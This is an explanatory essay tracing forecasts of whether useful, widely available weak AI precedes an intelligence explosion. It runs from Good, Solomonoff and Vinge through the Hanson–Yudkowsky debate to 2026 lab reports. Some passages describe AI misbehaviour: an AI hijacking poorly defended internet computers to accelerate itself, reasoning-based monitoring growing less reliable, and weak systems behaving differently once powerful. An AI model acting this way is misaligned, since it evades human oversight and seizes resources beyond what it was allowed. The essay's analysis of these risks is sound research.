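# Whether widely usable weak AI comes gradually before an intelligence explosion

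## What the claim says

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems build better AI systems, so that capability grows faster and faster. People have argued since the 1960s about whether one will happen, and they also disagree about the years just before it. Some forecasters expect weaker AI to be useful and widely available for years first. They think that by the time any system could drive runaway improvement, the public and governments would understand the technology, have experienced some of its harms and have had time to act. Others doubt that the world will have this chance to learn. They think runaway improvement could start inside a laboratory, from systems that looked unimpressive, or could follow warnings that people disagreed about.

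Much safety planning depends on who is right. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two scenarios. If AI goes from solving toy problems to changing the world in one step, developers can only prepare by rehearsing for that moment and treating today's models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI treated GPT-2, an early text generator, this way and at first withheld it for fear of misuse. If AI instead arrives as a series of steadily more useful systems, developers can make the next one safer by watching how people use and abuse the current one. OpenAI now expects this gradual progress and gives it as a reason for releasing models step by step. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells access to its models, but the logic doesn't depend on who puts it forward. Learning by trial and error does require that people survive the trials and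 have time between them.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an explosion would by default leave no time for long deliberation, and that some measures, such as agreements to share power afterwards, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI that speeds up AI research would make each new model a larger jump over the last, so society would lose its chance to learn from the harms caused by moderately powerful systems.

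### The loop and the vocabulary

The mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it as an AI-driven acceleration in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less.

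The mechanism is a feedback loop. A developer uses an AI system to help with AI research by writing code, running experiments and proposing what to try next, which is like hiring more researchers. This larger workforce produces a better system sooner than people alone would have, and the better system then joins the research and enlarges the workforce again. Software improvements can feed back quickly because a new model can start work almost at once, while chip improvements take longer because they depend on factories.

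The loop will not necessarily speed up. Each round adds research labour, but the easy discoveries are made first, experiments use up computing power, a large training run can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues judge that the loop could accelerate despite these limits, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Since 2023, forecasters have built growth equations to work out whether it would. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers in the field as divided on whether such explosions are possible at all.

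The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but authors define the term differently. Ord applies it to any case in which AI helps to build better AI, even if people still do almost all the work and the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that no such system exists yet. Recursive self-improvement is therefore already under way in Ord's sense, but may never happen in Anthropic's. Ord's broader sense better suits a question about gradualness because it allows the loop to be weak before it is strong. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds "singularity", which often appears alongside the other two terms. The loop is the mechanism, the explosion is the process, and the singularity is the supposed end state.

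"Takeoff" is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The gradual phase in dispute comes before takeoff and involves weak AI, meaning AI that is useful but cannot drive runaway improvement. The philosopher John Searle used "weak AI" differently, for programs that only simulate thought and do not have minds. His distinction does not matter here, because a system without a mind could still speed up research.

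An AI that is "weak" in this sense can still be capable and dangerous. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. The model still counts as weak because, in September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automating AI research still had not reached the threshold for an explosion. They thought newer systems were probably getting close.

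### Five conditions

The hopeful forecast bundles together five conditions, and it needs all of them:

1. Weaker systems come first.
2. They are useful.
3. They are open to many people.
4. The phase lasts long enough for people to respond.
5. Experience with weaker systems teaches the right lesson in time.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails. For instance, a forerunner may exist but be useless. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares guns with nuclear weapons. The fifteenth-century arquebus was slower and much less accurate than a crossbow, but it was worth having because it was easier to use and did more damage. Guns then improved over centuries. A fission bomb needs many breakthroughs together before any chain reaction occurs, so a bomb programme that lacks one of them has produced little of use. The essay predicts that AI will be more like guns because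 it is commercially valuable and many groups are working on it, so somebody will probably find and sell the slightly worse version first. That inference fails if general intelligence, like a fission bomb, does not work until the last part is in place.

A useful system can also go unnoticed by the public. Anthropic's staff worked with Claude Mythos Preview before its release. When the company polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI, though Anthropic suspects the true gain was somewhat lower. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish it. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use the relevant systems internally first, so a large part of AI research could become automated without anyone outside noticing. They add that existing reporting rules either cover such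 use poorly or don't specify what companies must disclose.

Public access to AI does not guarantee enough time to respond to it. According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours. This progress was public, but if a legislature had started studying Claude Opus 3 and taken two years over its bill, AI would by then have been able to complete tasks 180 times as long. Expert bodies have also struggled to keep up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, recounts that the annual International AI Safety Report needed two interim updates in late 2025 because capabilities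 were advancing too fast for its schedule.

Even long public experience with AI may mislead people. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced programmers used the AI coding tools of early 2025. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster, but they were actually 19 percent slower. Coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is no guide to what AI can do now, but it does show that skilled users can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

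Other lessons are correct when people learn them but later stop being true. OpenAI has watched for bad intentions in its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company's own evaluations show that it can rely on this method less and less as models grow more capable. People could keep trusting the method after it has begun to fail because it had worked well for several years.

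### Three different speeds

Whether a phase lasts "long enough" depends on whether one is tracking capability, use of the technology, or change in society, since these advance at different speeds. Sarma and colleagues separate the corresponding milestones: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is part of widely used products; and when it measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 may therefore both be right.

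The gaps between these milestones vary widely. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but a study of Danish workers found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. When American factories adopted electricity, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first installations. Sarma and colleagues use this precedent with some caution, because software spreads almost instantly and very capable AI might help with its own adoption.

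AI use can keep spreading even if AI capability stops improving. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, conservatively estimates that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. A medium-sized firm could then afford work that only the richest laboratories can afford now.

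The reverse case, in which capability rises quickly inside laboratories while use spreads slowly, is the worrying one for anyone counting on the public to learn about AI as it develops. Outsiders would have little to observe until a company deployed its system. Fast adoption also doesn't guarantee that society will adapt quickly. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

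Some of the disagreement over "slow" and "fast" takeoff comes from mixing these speeds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by capability, using the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months to years, and fast if it took minutes to days. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on the growth of world output. A takeoff can count as "slow" on that test even if the economy grows faster than it ever has. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* notes that the terminology is awkward because a takeoff labelled "slow" can still be fast.

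### What the two sides disagree about

The RAND report briefly summarizes the positions. It reviews other people's work, and language models drafted most of its text under its authors' direction, so it is better evidence of what the camps believe than of which camp is right. Its question is how quickly capabilities will improve once AI reaches human level on key tasks, and whether anyone will be able to observe the improvement in time to respond.

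On the gradual view, AI will speed up AI development slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. Developers will deploy each improvement, and its effects will be visible before the next big advance. Progress from human-level to vastly superhuman AI then takes years. On the rapid view, once AI can do a substantial share of AI research, self-improvement could compress years of progress into weeks or months, and this could happen inside laboratories before much of that progress affected the economy. Sarma and colleagues also describe a camp that expects bottlenecks to persist. Its members think superintelligence could come a decade or more after AI research is fully automated, because discoveries get harder or because hardware and data run short.

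The gradual view, in this form, makes a claim about technology and a claim about companies. AI's help could grow from slight to modest to dramatic without any sudden jump, but the public would see this only if developers kept releasing what they built, which the technology doesn't force them to do.

The gradual view is compatible with an intelligence explosion, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains. The classic argument for an explosion holds that improvement must be very fast once a machine is above human level in every relevant skill. It leaves open how the pace changes before then. The pace might stay flat until that point and then leap, or it might climb all the way, as systems that help a little with AI research give way to systems that help a lot. If the research problem is equally hard in both cases, the explosion comes sooner when the pace climbs, because AI has been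 helping for longer. The leap requires a further premise, that a system's attempts to improve AI peter out below some threshold and become self-sustaining above it. The essay quotes Christiano as saying that safety researchers roughly agree about what follows human-level AI, and that "the main disagreement is about what happens in advance of that."

Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction in its safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as computing power, research effort and data increase. It does not assume that they rise smoothly over time. If AI systems come to supply the research effort, these inputs could grow very quickly. Capabilities could then rise sharply within a short time, even if they rose smoothly relative to the inputs. In that case weaker systems would still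 come first, but nobody would have enough time before stronger ones arrived.

In a September 2026 essay, Pachocki describes roughly this future. The essay describes reasoning models as a fast-growing part of the economy, already useful and widely used. Pachocki strongly expects, based on OpenAI's internal results, that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, but worries that "no one is prepared" for what would follow.

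## 1965 to 2005: the first forecasts

The early writers on the intelligence explosion said much more about the explosion than about the years before it. They discussed those years mostly in asides, such as replies to critics and remarks about funding. I. J. Good published the basic argument in 1965. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, expressed it as an equation in 1985. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked in 1993 and again in 2005 what people would notice beforehand.

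### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Others had the idea before Good. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes a 1949 lecture in which John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity. Machines below that level could only build machines simpler than themselves, while above it the process of machines building machines could become "explosive". Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people. If von Neumann's critical level exists, people might get little warning, because machines just below it would show no sign of runaway improvement.

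In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) opened by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

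Good's definition guarantees that the machine can design better machines. Whether an explosion follows depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, which Good did not examine. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen but gave no rate for it. His argument is also consistent with weaker machines having been in wide use for fifty years beforehand, or not at all.

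In an aside in the paper, Good responded to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good conceded that a machine with only ordinary intellectual ability would be uneconomical, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He offered no evidence for the factor of two. If he was right, nobody would have much reason to stop at human level, and the first machine worth paying for would set off the intelligence explosion. There would then be no period beforehand in which machines about as clever as people were in ordinary use.

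An earlier essay implied an even less impressive forerunner, one that would look worse than programs that already existed. Programs could already play draughts and prove elementary theorems, but Good (1962) suggested in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would probably cost many times as much, and matching the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to that cost. People could then educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

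The same essay describes something close to weak AI that many people could use. Good imagined machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. They would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading. But he described these machines as what people might have to settle for if machine intelligence had a ceiling. He thought the odds were against a ceiling and guessed that the explosive development would come in 1978. He did not suggest that the world might have the useful machines for years before the explosion.

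In 1965, Good wrote that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship. His example was chess, where the machine contributed speed and accuracy and the player contributed imagination. J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* had already described such a partnership, in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work.

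He expected the feats of about 1980 to attract large grants. He worried that simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that funders would provide more than a small fraction of that before seeing the machine work. He valued the weaker machines chiefly as a way to persuade funders. This complicates the hopeful forecast, since impressive early systems can alert the public but also bring in money that shortens the time left to respond.

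Good wanted people to prepare by discussing the problem in advance, and this preparation did not depend on the public gaining experience with weaker machines. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good 1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

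### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave the interim a timetable. He divided the development of AI into seven milestones:

- **A:** the Dartmouth summer meeting of 1956, which began modern AI research.
- **B:** a general theory of problem solving, including the kind that people call creative. He put this between 1 and 50 years away, with 2 to 25 years much more likely.
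- **C:** a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- **D:** a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads to solve problems. C and D might both arrive within five or ten years of B.
- **E:** a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields for which people designed it, only a few years after C and D.
- **F:** machines with about the capacity of the whole computer science community, about ten years after E.
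- **G:** machines with many times that capacity, about eleven years after F.

Solomonoff thought the lack of a general theory was holding AI back, and he complained that commercial success was making this worse by drawing bright graduate students into industrial applications. Companies were buying expert systems, programs built on many facts about a particular field, and public awareness of them was growing rapidly. He suspected that these systems would run into serious limits, because they imitated conscious reasoning while much of human thought is unconscious. On his account, the AI that people could use in 1985 was largely a detour, and becoming familiar with it would have taught them little about the machines that mattered.

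Solomonoff based the ten years from E to F on the price of hardware. He estimated that a human-level machine might cost several hundred thousand dollars by about 2005, with the price halving every four years or so. Training the first machine would be very expensive, but copying its memory into the next would cost very little. A human-level machine is well worth building if the copies are cheap, which answers Bowden's objection without appealing to ultraintelligence. At most several thousand scientists and engineers were responsible for advances in computing, so ten thousand copies would roughly match them. The copies would also help build more machines faster.

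### How the equation reaches infinity

To get from F to G, Solomonoff wrote down two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on machines, and t is time in years. The first equation gives the growth of the community as spending multiplied by what each dollar buys:

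dc/dt = Rx

The second gives the proportional rate at which computing gets cheaper, which depends on how many people and machines are working on it:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The constant A comes from the historical trend. Computing power per dollar doubled every four years with only the human community at work (c constant at 1), so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. If the community is twice as large, the doubling takes two years.

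Combining the equations takes a few lines of algebra. The second is the same as dx/dt = Acx. Multiply both sides by R, and replace Rx on the right with dc/dt, which the first equation allows. The result is R(dx/dt) = Ac(dc/dt), and the right-hand side is the rate of change of Ac²/2. Since x and c both start at 1, adding up the changes from the start gives R(x − 1) = A(c² − 1)/2. Replacing Rx with dc/dt once more gives Solomonoff's equation:

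dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

At the start c² − 1 is zero, so the community grows only as fast as spending allows. Later the squared term dominates, and each doubling of c takes about half as long as the one before, whereas under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. The shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 2, so for any positive R, c becomes infinite at a definite date.

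R is the share of the human community's capacity that a year's spending would buy at starting prices. In Solomonoff's example, machines equal to the whole community cost 100 million dollars at the start, so R = 0.1 means spending 10 million dollars a year.

| R | Yearly spending in the example | Years until c becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million dollars | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 10 million dollars | 11.11 |
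| 0.01 | 1 million dollars | 21.51 |

Direct integration gives about 0.1 year less in each case, a negligible difference. Spending a hundred times less makes the wait for the infinite point less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from feedback between cheaper computing and a larger community. If the equation were right, a fairly modest laboratory could therefore afford to start the process.

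The starting price also gives a date. Solomonoff guessed that hardware with a brain's computing power cost 10 million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion. At the prevailing rate, that total would fall a thousandfold in about forty years, to 100 million dollars around 2025. Adding eleven more years gives about 2036.

Growth over those eleven years is far from uniform. With R at 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double under the equation. It reaches ten times its original size about fourteen months before the infinite point, and a hundred times only about six weeks before. People watching from outside would see modest acceleration for years and then have very little time left. A takeoff can therefore be gradual, in the sense of having no sudden jump, even if most of the change comes at the very end.

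Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that point, and settled for a growth factor of at least 100, which was enough for G. He thought the weakest part was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. Earlier price drops had needed radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and past performance was the only reason to expect more of them. His second equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, however many discoveries people have already made. In later growth models, this is an open question.

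In an afterthought, he wrote that his hardware estimate might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. He thought he might also have overestimated the machine needed to match the profession by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas far better than separate scientists can. He expected these errors to partly cancel.

### A century of inventions in one year

Solomonoff's concern about society follows from the growth factor. A scientific community a hundred times as large could make a hundred years of discoveries in one. He listed advances from the previous century, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and large computers. Any one of these might take a person years to understand, and he asked readers to imagine receiving them all in one year.

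Earlier technologies had usually spread slowly, which gave people time to understand their effects and to adjust both the technology and the culture. Solomonoff thought this had helped, but not always enough. Nuclear energy had been widely discussed for four decades, yet in his view people had still spent enormous sums on weapons that brought no security and on power stations that cost much more than expected. His example counts against the view that a long gradual phase of AI would be sufficient.

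Solomonoff proposed two remedies. First, the machines could explain each new technology in terms that people understand, and people would be foolish to use any technology that the machines could not explain this way. Second, the machines could predict the results of social policies, although publishing a prediction can change people's behaviour and so make the prediction false. He expected predictions to become much better at G, but the flood of inventions would already have begun by then. He added that people might not use even good predictions wisely.

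### Vinge's symptoms

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point at which old models of the world stop working. Such intelligence might come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, or from people who become superhuman through close connections with computers or through biology.

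Unlike Good, Vinge described what people would see as an intelligence explosion approached. He expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press for a while, since it was probably foolish to hope for human-level AI on hardware much weaker than a brain. Then machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs. Mathematics software and computer-aided design had already removed much of the drudgery from technical work, and truly productive work was becoming limited to a smaller and smaller elite. Vinge expected the old predictions of mass technological unemployment to finally come true. He also expected ideas to spread ever faster, with even the most radical quickly becoming commonplace.

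All this is compatible with a long and public gradual phase, but Vinge thought the event that triggered the Singularity would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that "all our previous models were catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humans among the animals, for what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, later.

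Symptoms such as rising unemployment could convince people that something large was coming, but they would not know which experiment would trigger it. Vinge expected the idea of a singularity to become commonplace, but thought the event might still be a great surprise. His description of the trigger has held up less well than his list of symptoms. AI companies were already using highly capable models for research in 2026, so if an explosion starts with the successors of those models, researchers will hardly be able to say that the previous models were inert. They could still be surprised by how much difference the next improvement made.

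Vinge also argued that even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He thought people might have some choice in how the process began, and compared it to an avalanche that a small push can start. But he admitted that perhaps nobody would know which push was the right one.

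### Soft and hard takeoff

By the late 1990s Vinge was using the term "takeoff" to discuss how fast the event would happen. In *Singularity*, an online exchange, Vinge (1998) ranked a "very hard takeoff" as the most likely outcome, ahead of no singularity at all. In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) contrasted a soft takeoff with a hard one. In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes "without obvious precursors".

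That definition of a hard takeoff makes two claims, one about how long the transition lasts and one about what people could have seen beforehand. The first could be true without the second, since a transition lasting four days might follow decades of visible progress, much as Vinge's 1993 essay had suggested. The second claim gives more reason to doubt that people could learn in time. Vinge compared the precursors of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought such an event might be beyond any rational planning. He suggested that it could begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment or as the chaotic climax of a military arms race.

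He took this possibility seriously because of analogies. In a later essay that Gizmodo quotes, he pointed to the Slammer worm, malware that spread rapidly across the internet, and to early humans, who could change their surroundings far faster than other animals. The worm is good evidence that software can spread quickly, but it did not become more intelligent as it spread. Humans did transform the world, but over much longer than 100 hours. Neither example shows that a machine could redesign itself within days.

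Vinge found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff but saw many reasons for hope in a soft one. To help bring about a soft takeoff, he proposed intelligence amplification, meaning tools that make people more capable. Thousands of researchers were already working on such tools, many of them without thinking about the Singularity. Better tools might not slow the transition, but they could help researchers keep up as it approached. Together with the internet, they could also let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow events and offer advice. He therefore wanted as many people as possible to benefit from the research and much more of it to be public, since nobody could ban secret military work.

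This comes close to the modern case for giving the public access to weak AI. A large, well-equipped public can advise on a transition that lasts years, but if the transition takes four days, most people will learn about it afterwards, and their tools will have helped only if they used them to prepare. Vinge also took seriously a friend's warning that amplification would give more power to creatures with a violent evolutionary past. In a later talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) conceded that sudden, extreme amplification would not be especially safe, but added that it could proceed gradually. He kept his window of 2005 to 2030 and thought people could keep up with early events and perhaps influence them.

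### Which of the five conditions they accepted

All three authors expected weaker systems to come first and to be useful, but Good accepted little beyond that. He did not discuss public access to the weaker machines, and he wanted the ultraintelligent ones eventually combined into a single machine controlled by the United Nations. He hoped there would be time to discuss safeguards, but his argument did not show that there would be, and he did not expect people to learn from the weaker machines what those safeguards should be.

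Solomonoff's timetable allowed about twenty-one years between the first human-level machine and milestone G, but he doubted that this was long enough for people to absorb what came at the end. Nuclear energy had also made him doubt that people would learn the right lesson even if they had decades. He noted the growing public awareness of expert systems but made no forecast about who would have access to later machines.

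Of the three, only Vinge treated wide access as a goal to work for. He thought there would be enough time for this only in a soft takeoff. He was divided on whether people would learn in time. In 1993 he expected competition to defeat even governments that fully understood the danger, but in 2005 he hoped that a better-equipped public might provide "safe counsel".

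## 2008 to 2014: one project or a whole economy

Good, Solomonoff and Vinge wrote mainly about how fast an intelligence explosion would be. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, to debate whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, or whether progress would spread through an economy of groups that compete and trade. The answer affects how much weak AI the public would see beforehand, because a project that can improve itself without customers doesn't have to sell products, as trading groups do.

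*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. Yudkowsky used "foom" for a rise in capability that is both fast and local, taking weeks or hours and leaving one AI far smarter than anything else. He observed that most critics objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to it happening in one place.

### Hanson: many small improvements

Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve one another, keeps the results to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

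The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build ever better computer tools and then led a skilled team that tried to do it. In 1968, Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Engelbart had been right about where computing was going, but the tools had not made his team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

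Hanson applied this to minds by distinguishing architecture from content. Architecture is a system's most important and least modular features, and content is its many small, separable ones, including facts and habits of attention. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share standards that let them copy it, the whole AI industry could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Hanson admired Cyc, a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat to give a machine common sense by entering a huge number of facts. In a 2010 post, he compared minds to cities. He argued that cities work well mostly because people get many details right, so nobody fears that a genius will discover a theory of cities and use it to conquer the world.

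Hanson also tried to estimate how many great insights a foom would need. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold. He thought this was nowhere near enough, since a machine starting well below one person would have to outgrow billions of people. He guessed that the total growth was more than twenty orders of magnitude, supposedly within about a week. Yudkowsky replied that this was not his forecast. He expected that it would take some number of years to push an AI to the critical point, and that the AI would then grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it could build molecular machines, and by more afterwards.

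Hanson's other main evidence was economic history. He writes in *Foom Debate, Again* that dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains were spread more evenly with each jump, and he credits the jumps mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. He calls this evidence "useful if weak". Yudkowsky objected that anyone can choose a favourite set of precedents. He thought the origins of natural selection and of human minds were better ones, because each introduced a new process for producing designs.

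Hanson's alternative was still fast by ordinary standards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later blog post, summarises his view as a gradual revolution like those of farming and industry, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. But in 2008 Hanson wrote that past trends suggested watching for a transition lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred or a thousand times faster. He thought the cause might be "ems", human brains scanned and run as software, rather than AI that people had programmed. His view is more reassuring about how widely the change would be shared than about how long people would have to adapt.

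### Yudkowsky: a critical threshold

Yudkowsky argued that the processes behind past improvements had themselves hardly changed. Natural selection produced cats and people, but their genes rarely altered how selection worked. Scientists improved technology using brains with the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. An AI able to redesign itself would change the process that produces the improvements. Suppose someone asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, which is an ordinary programming task. If the AI itself runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and approach the next problem with a better memory.

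Whether this runs away depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each fission causes an average of k new fissions. As Fermi withdrew a control rod in steps, the radiation rose and levelled off each time. After the last step it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. k was then only 1.0006, and at 0.9994 the reaction would have died away. The comparison shows that a smooth change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, but not that AI has such a threshold. Fermi could also calculate his threshold in advance, which nobody could do for AI.

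Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, claimed that self-improvement would almost certainly either peter out or explode. He thought an AI would improve at a pace people can follow only if its returns diminished in exactly the right way, and he called this narrow possibility the "soft takeoff keyhole". One reader pointed out that the simplest equation for compound growth, in which a system improves in proportion to its ability, doesn't require such precision, because the growth rate can take any value. At 5 percent a year, ability doubles in fourteen years, and at 500 percent it doubles in about seven weeks.

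The reader is right about the equation, so Yudkowsky needed a reason to think that human timescales cover only a small part of the plausible range, and he offered one based on computer speed. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and under 10¹⁹ in a century, which he considered a narrow window. This argument is persuasive if the work consists of thinking, but less so if the AI must wait for experiments or new chip factories.

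He also described how an AI that was improving too slowly to worry anyone could suddenly speed up. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to carry out the changes it has planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents computers legally. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger system. He expected the real explosion to begin when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

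His case for a single winner rested on how hard it is to transfer knowledge between different kinds of AI. Two AIs that see the same apple form separate concepts of it, and each builds further thoughts on its own concept. In 2008, a developer could get examples to train a program on, but not ready-made understanding to add to it. It would therefore be far easier for an AI to apply an improvement to itself than to sell it to a differently built rival. Hanson answered that new technologies almost always start in incompatible forms and then converge on shared standards, and that companies work harder at compatibility than academic researchers do.

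### What people would see beforehand

Hanson thought weak AI would be useful and widely sold long before any machine became dominant, because trade makes the machines better. He imagined many developers with customers, each building on others' content. Developers would test their systems, and he thought they should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm. Developers would slow down if they or their insurers were worried. Information would also leak between competitors, which would limit any one firm's lead.

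Yudkowsky expected fewer useful AIs to come before an intelligence explosion. He accepted that a narrow program such as IBM's Deep Blue could beat people at chess in an inhuman, specialised way, but he doubted that anyone could build a machine with humanlike skill at biology research and nothing else. He thought such a skill depends on so much of the mind that having it alone would be like an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. He therefore expected that an AI good enough to replace a scientist could also learn many other jobs, including AI research.

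He did not rule out a visible approach to human level. He considered it possible but unlikely that researchers could push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability while it was still unable to improve itself much. He said this outcome would count against him to some degree. But his theory did not allow the same AI to continue smoothly to the level of a very smart person, and then somewhat beyond, without an explosion.

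They also disagreed about whether outsiders could intervene. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the explosion took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years may be difficult but "is hardly unheard-of". This reply depends on the developer choosing to keep the work secret, which would be hard for a business with customers.

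Yudkowsky also didn't think people would be safe if many AIs shared the gains. The AIs might trade improvements that no human brain could use, which would leave people in the position of a country that can't adopt any new technology. He doubted that developers could learn what they needed from testing weaker systems, because an AI's behaviour while it is weak may be a poor guide to what it will do once it is powerful. Bostrom later developed this worry into an argument that such tests could falsely reassure developers.

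### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's growth mathematics was unpersuasive. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the problem in a form that evidence could help settle. He asked how much more mental work a system could do after investing mental work in making itself smarter, and called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. The system could invest in a larger brain, a faster one or a better design. He described three broad outcomes.

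With low returns, the process dies out. Suppose each gain equals the base-10 logarithm of the work invested. A thousand units of work then yield 3 more. Investing all 1,003 units raises the gain only to about 3.001, so reinvesting the first gain adds almost nothing to the next.

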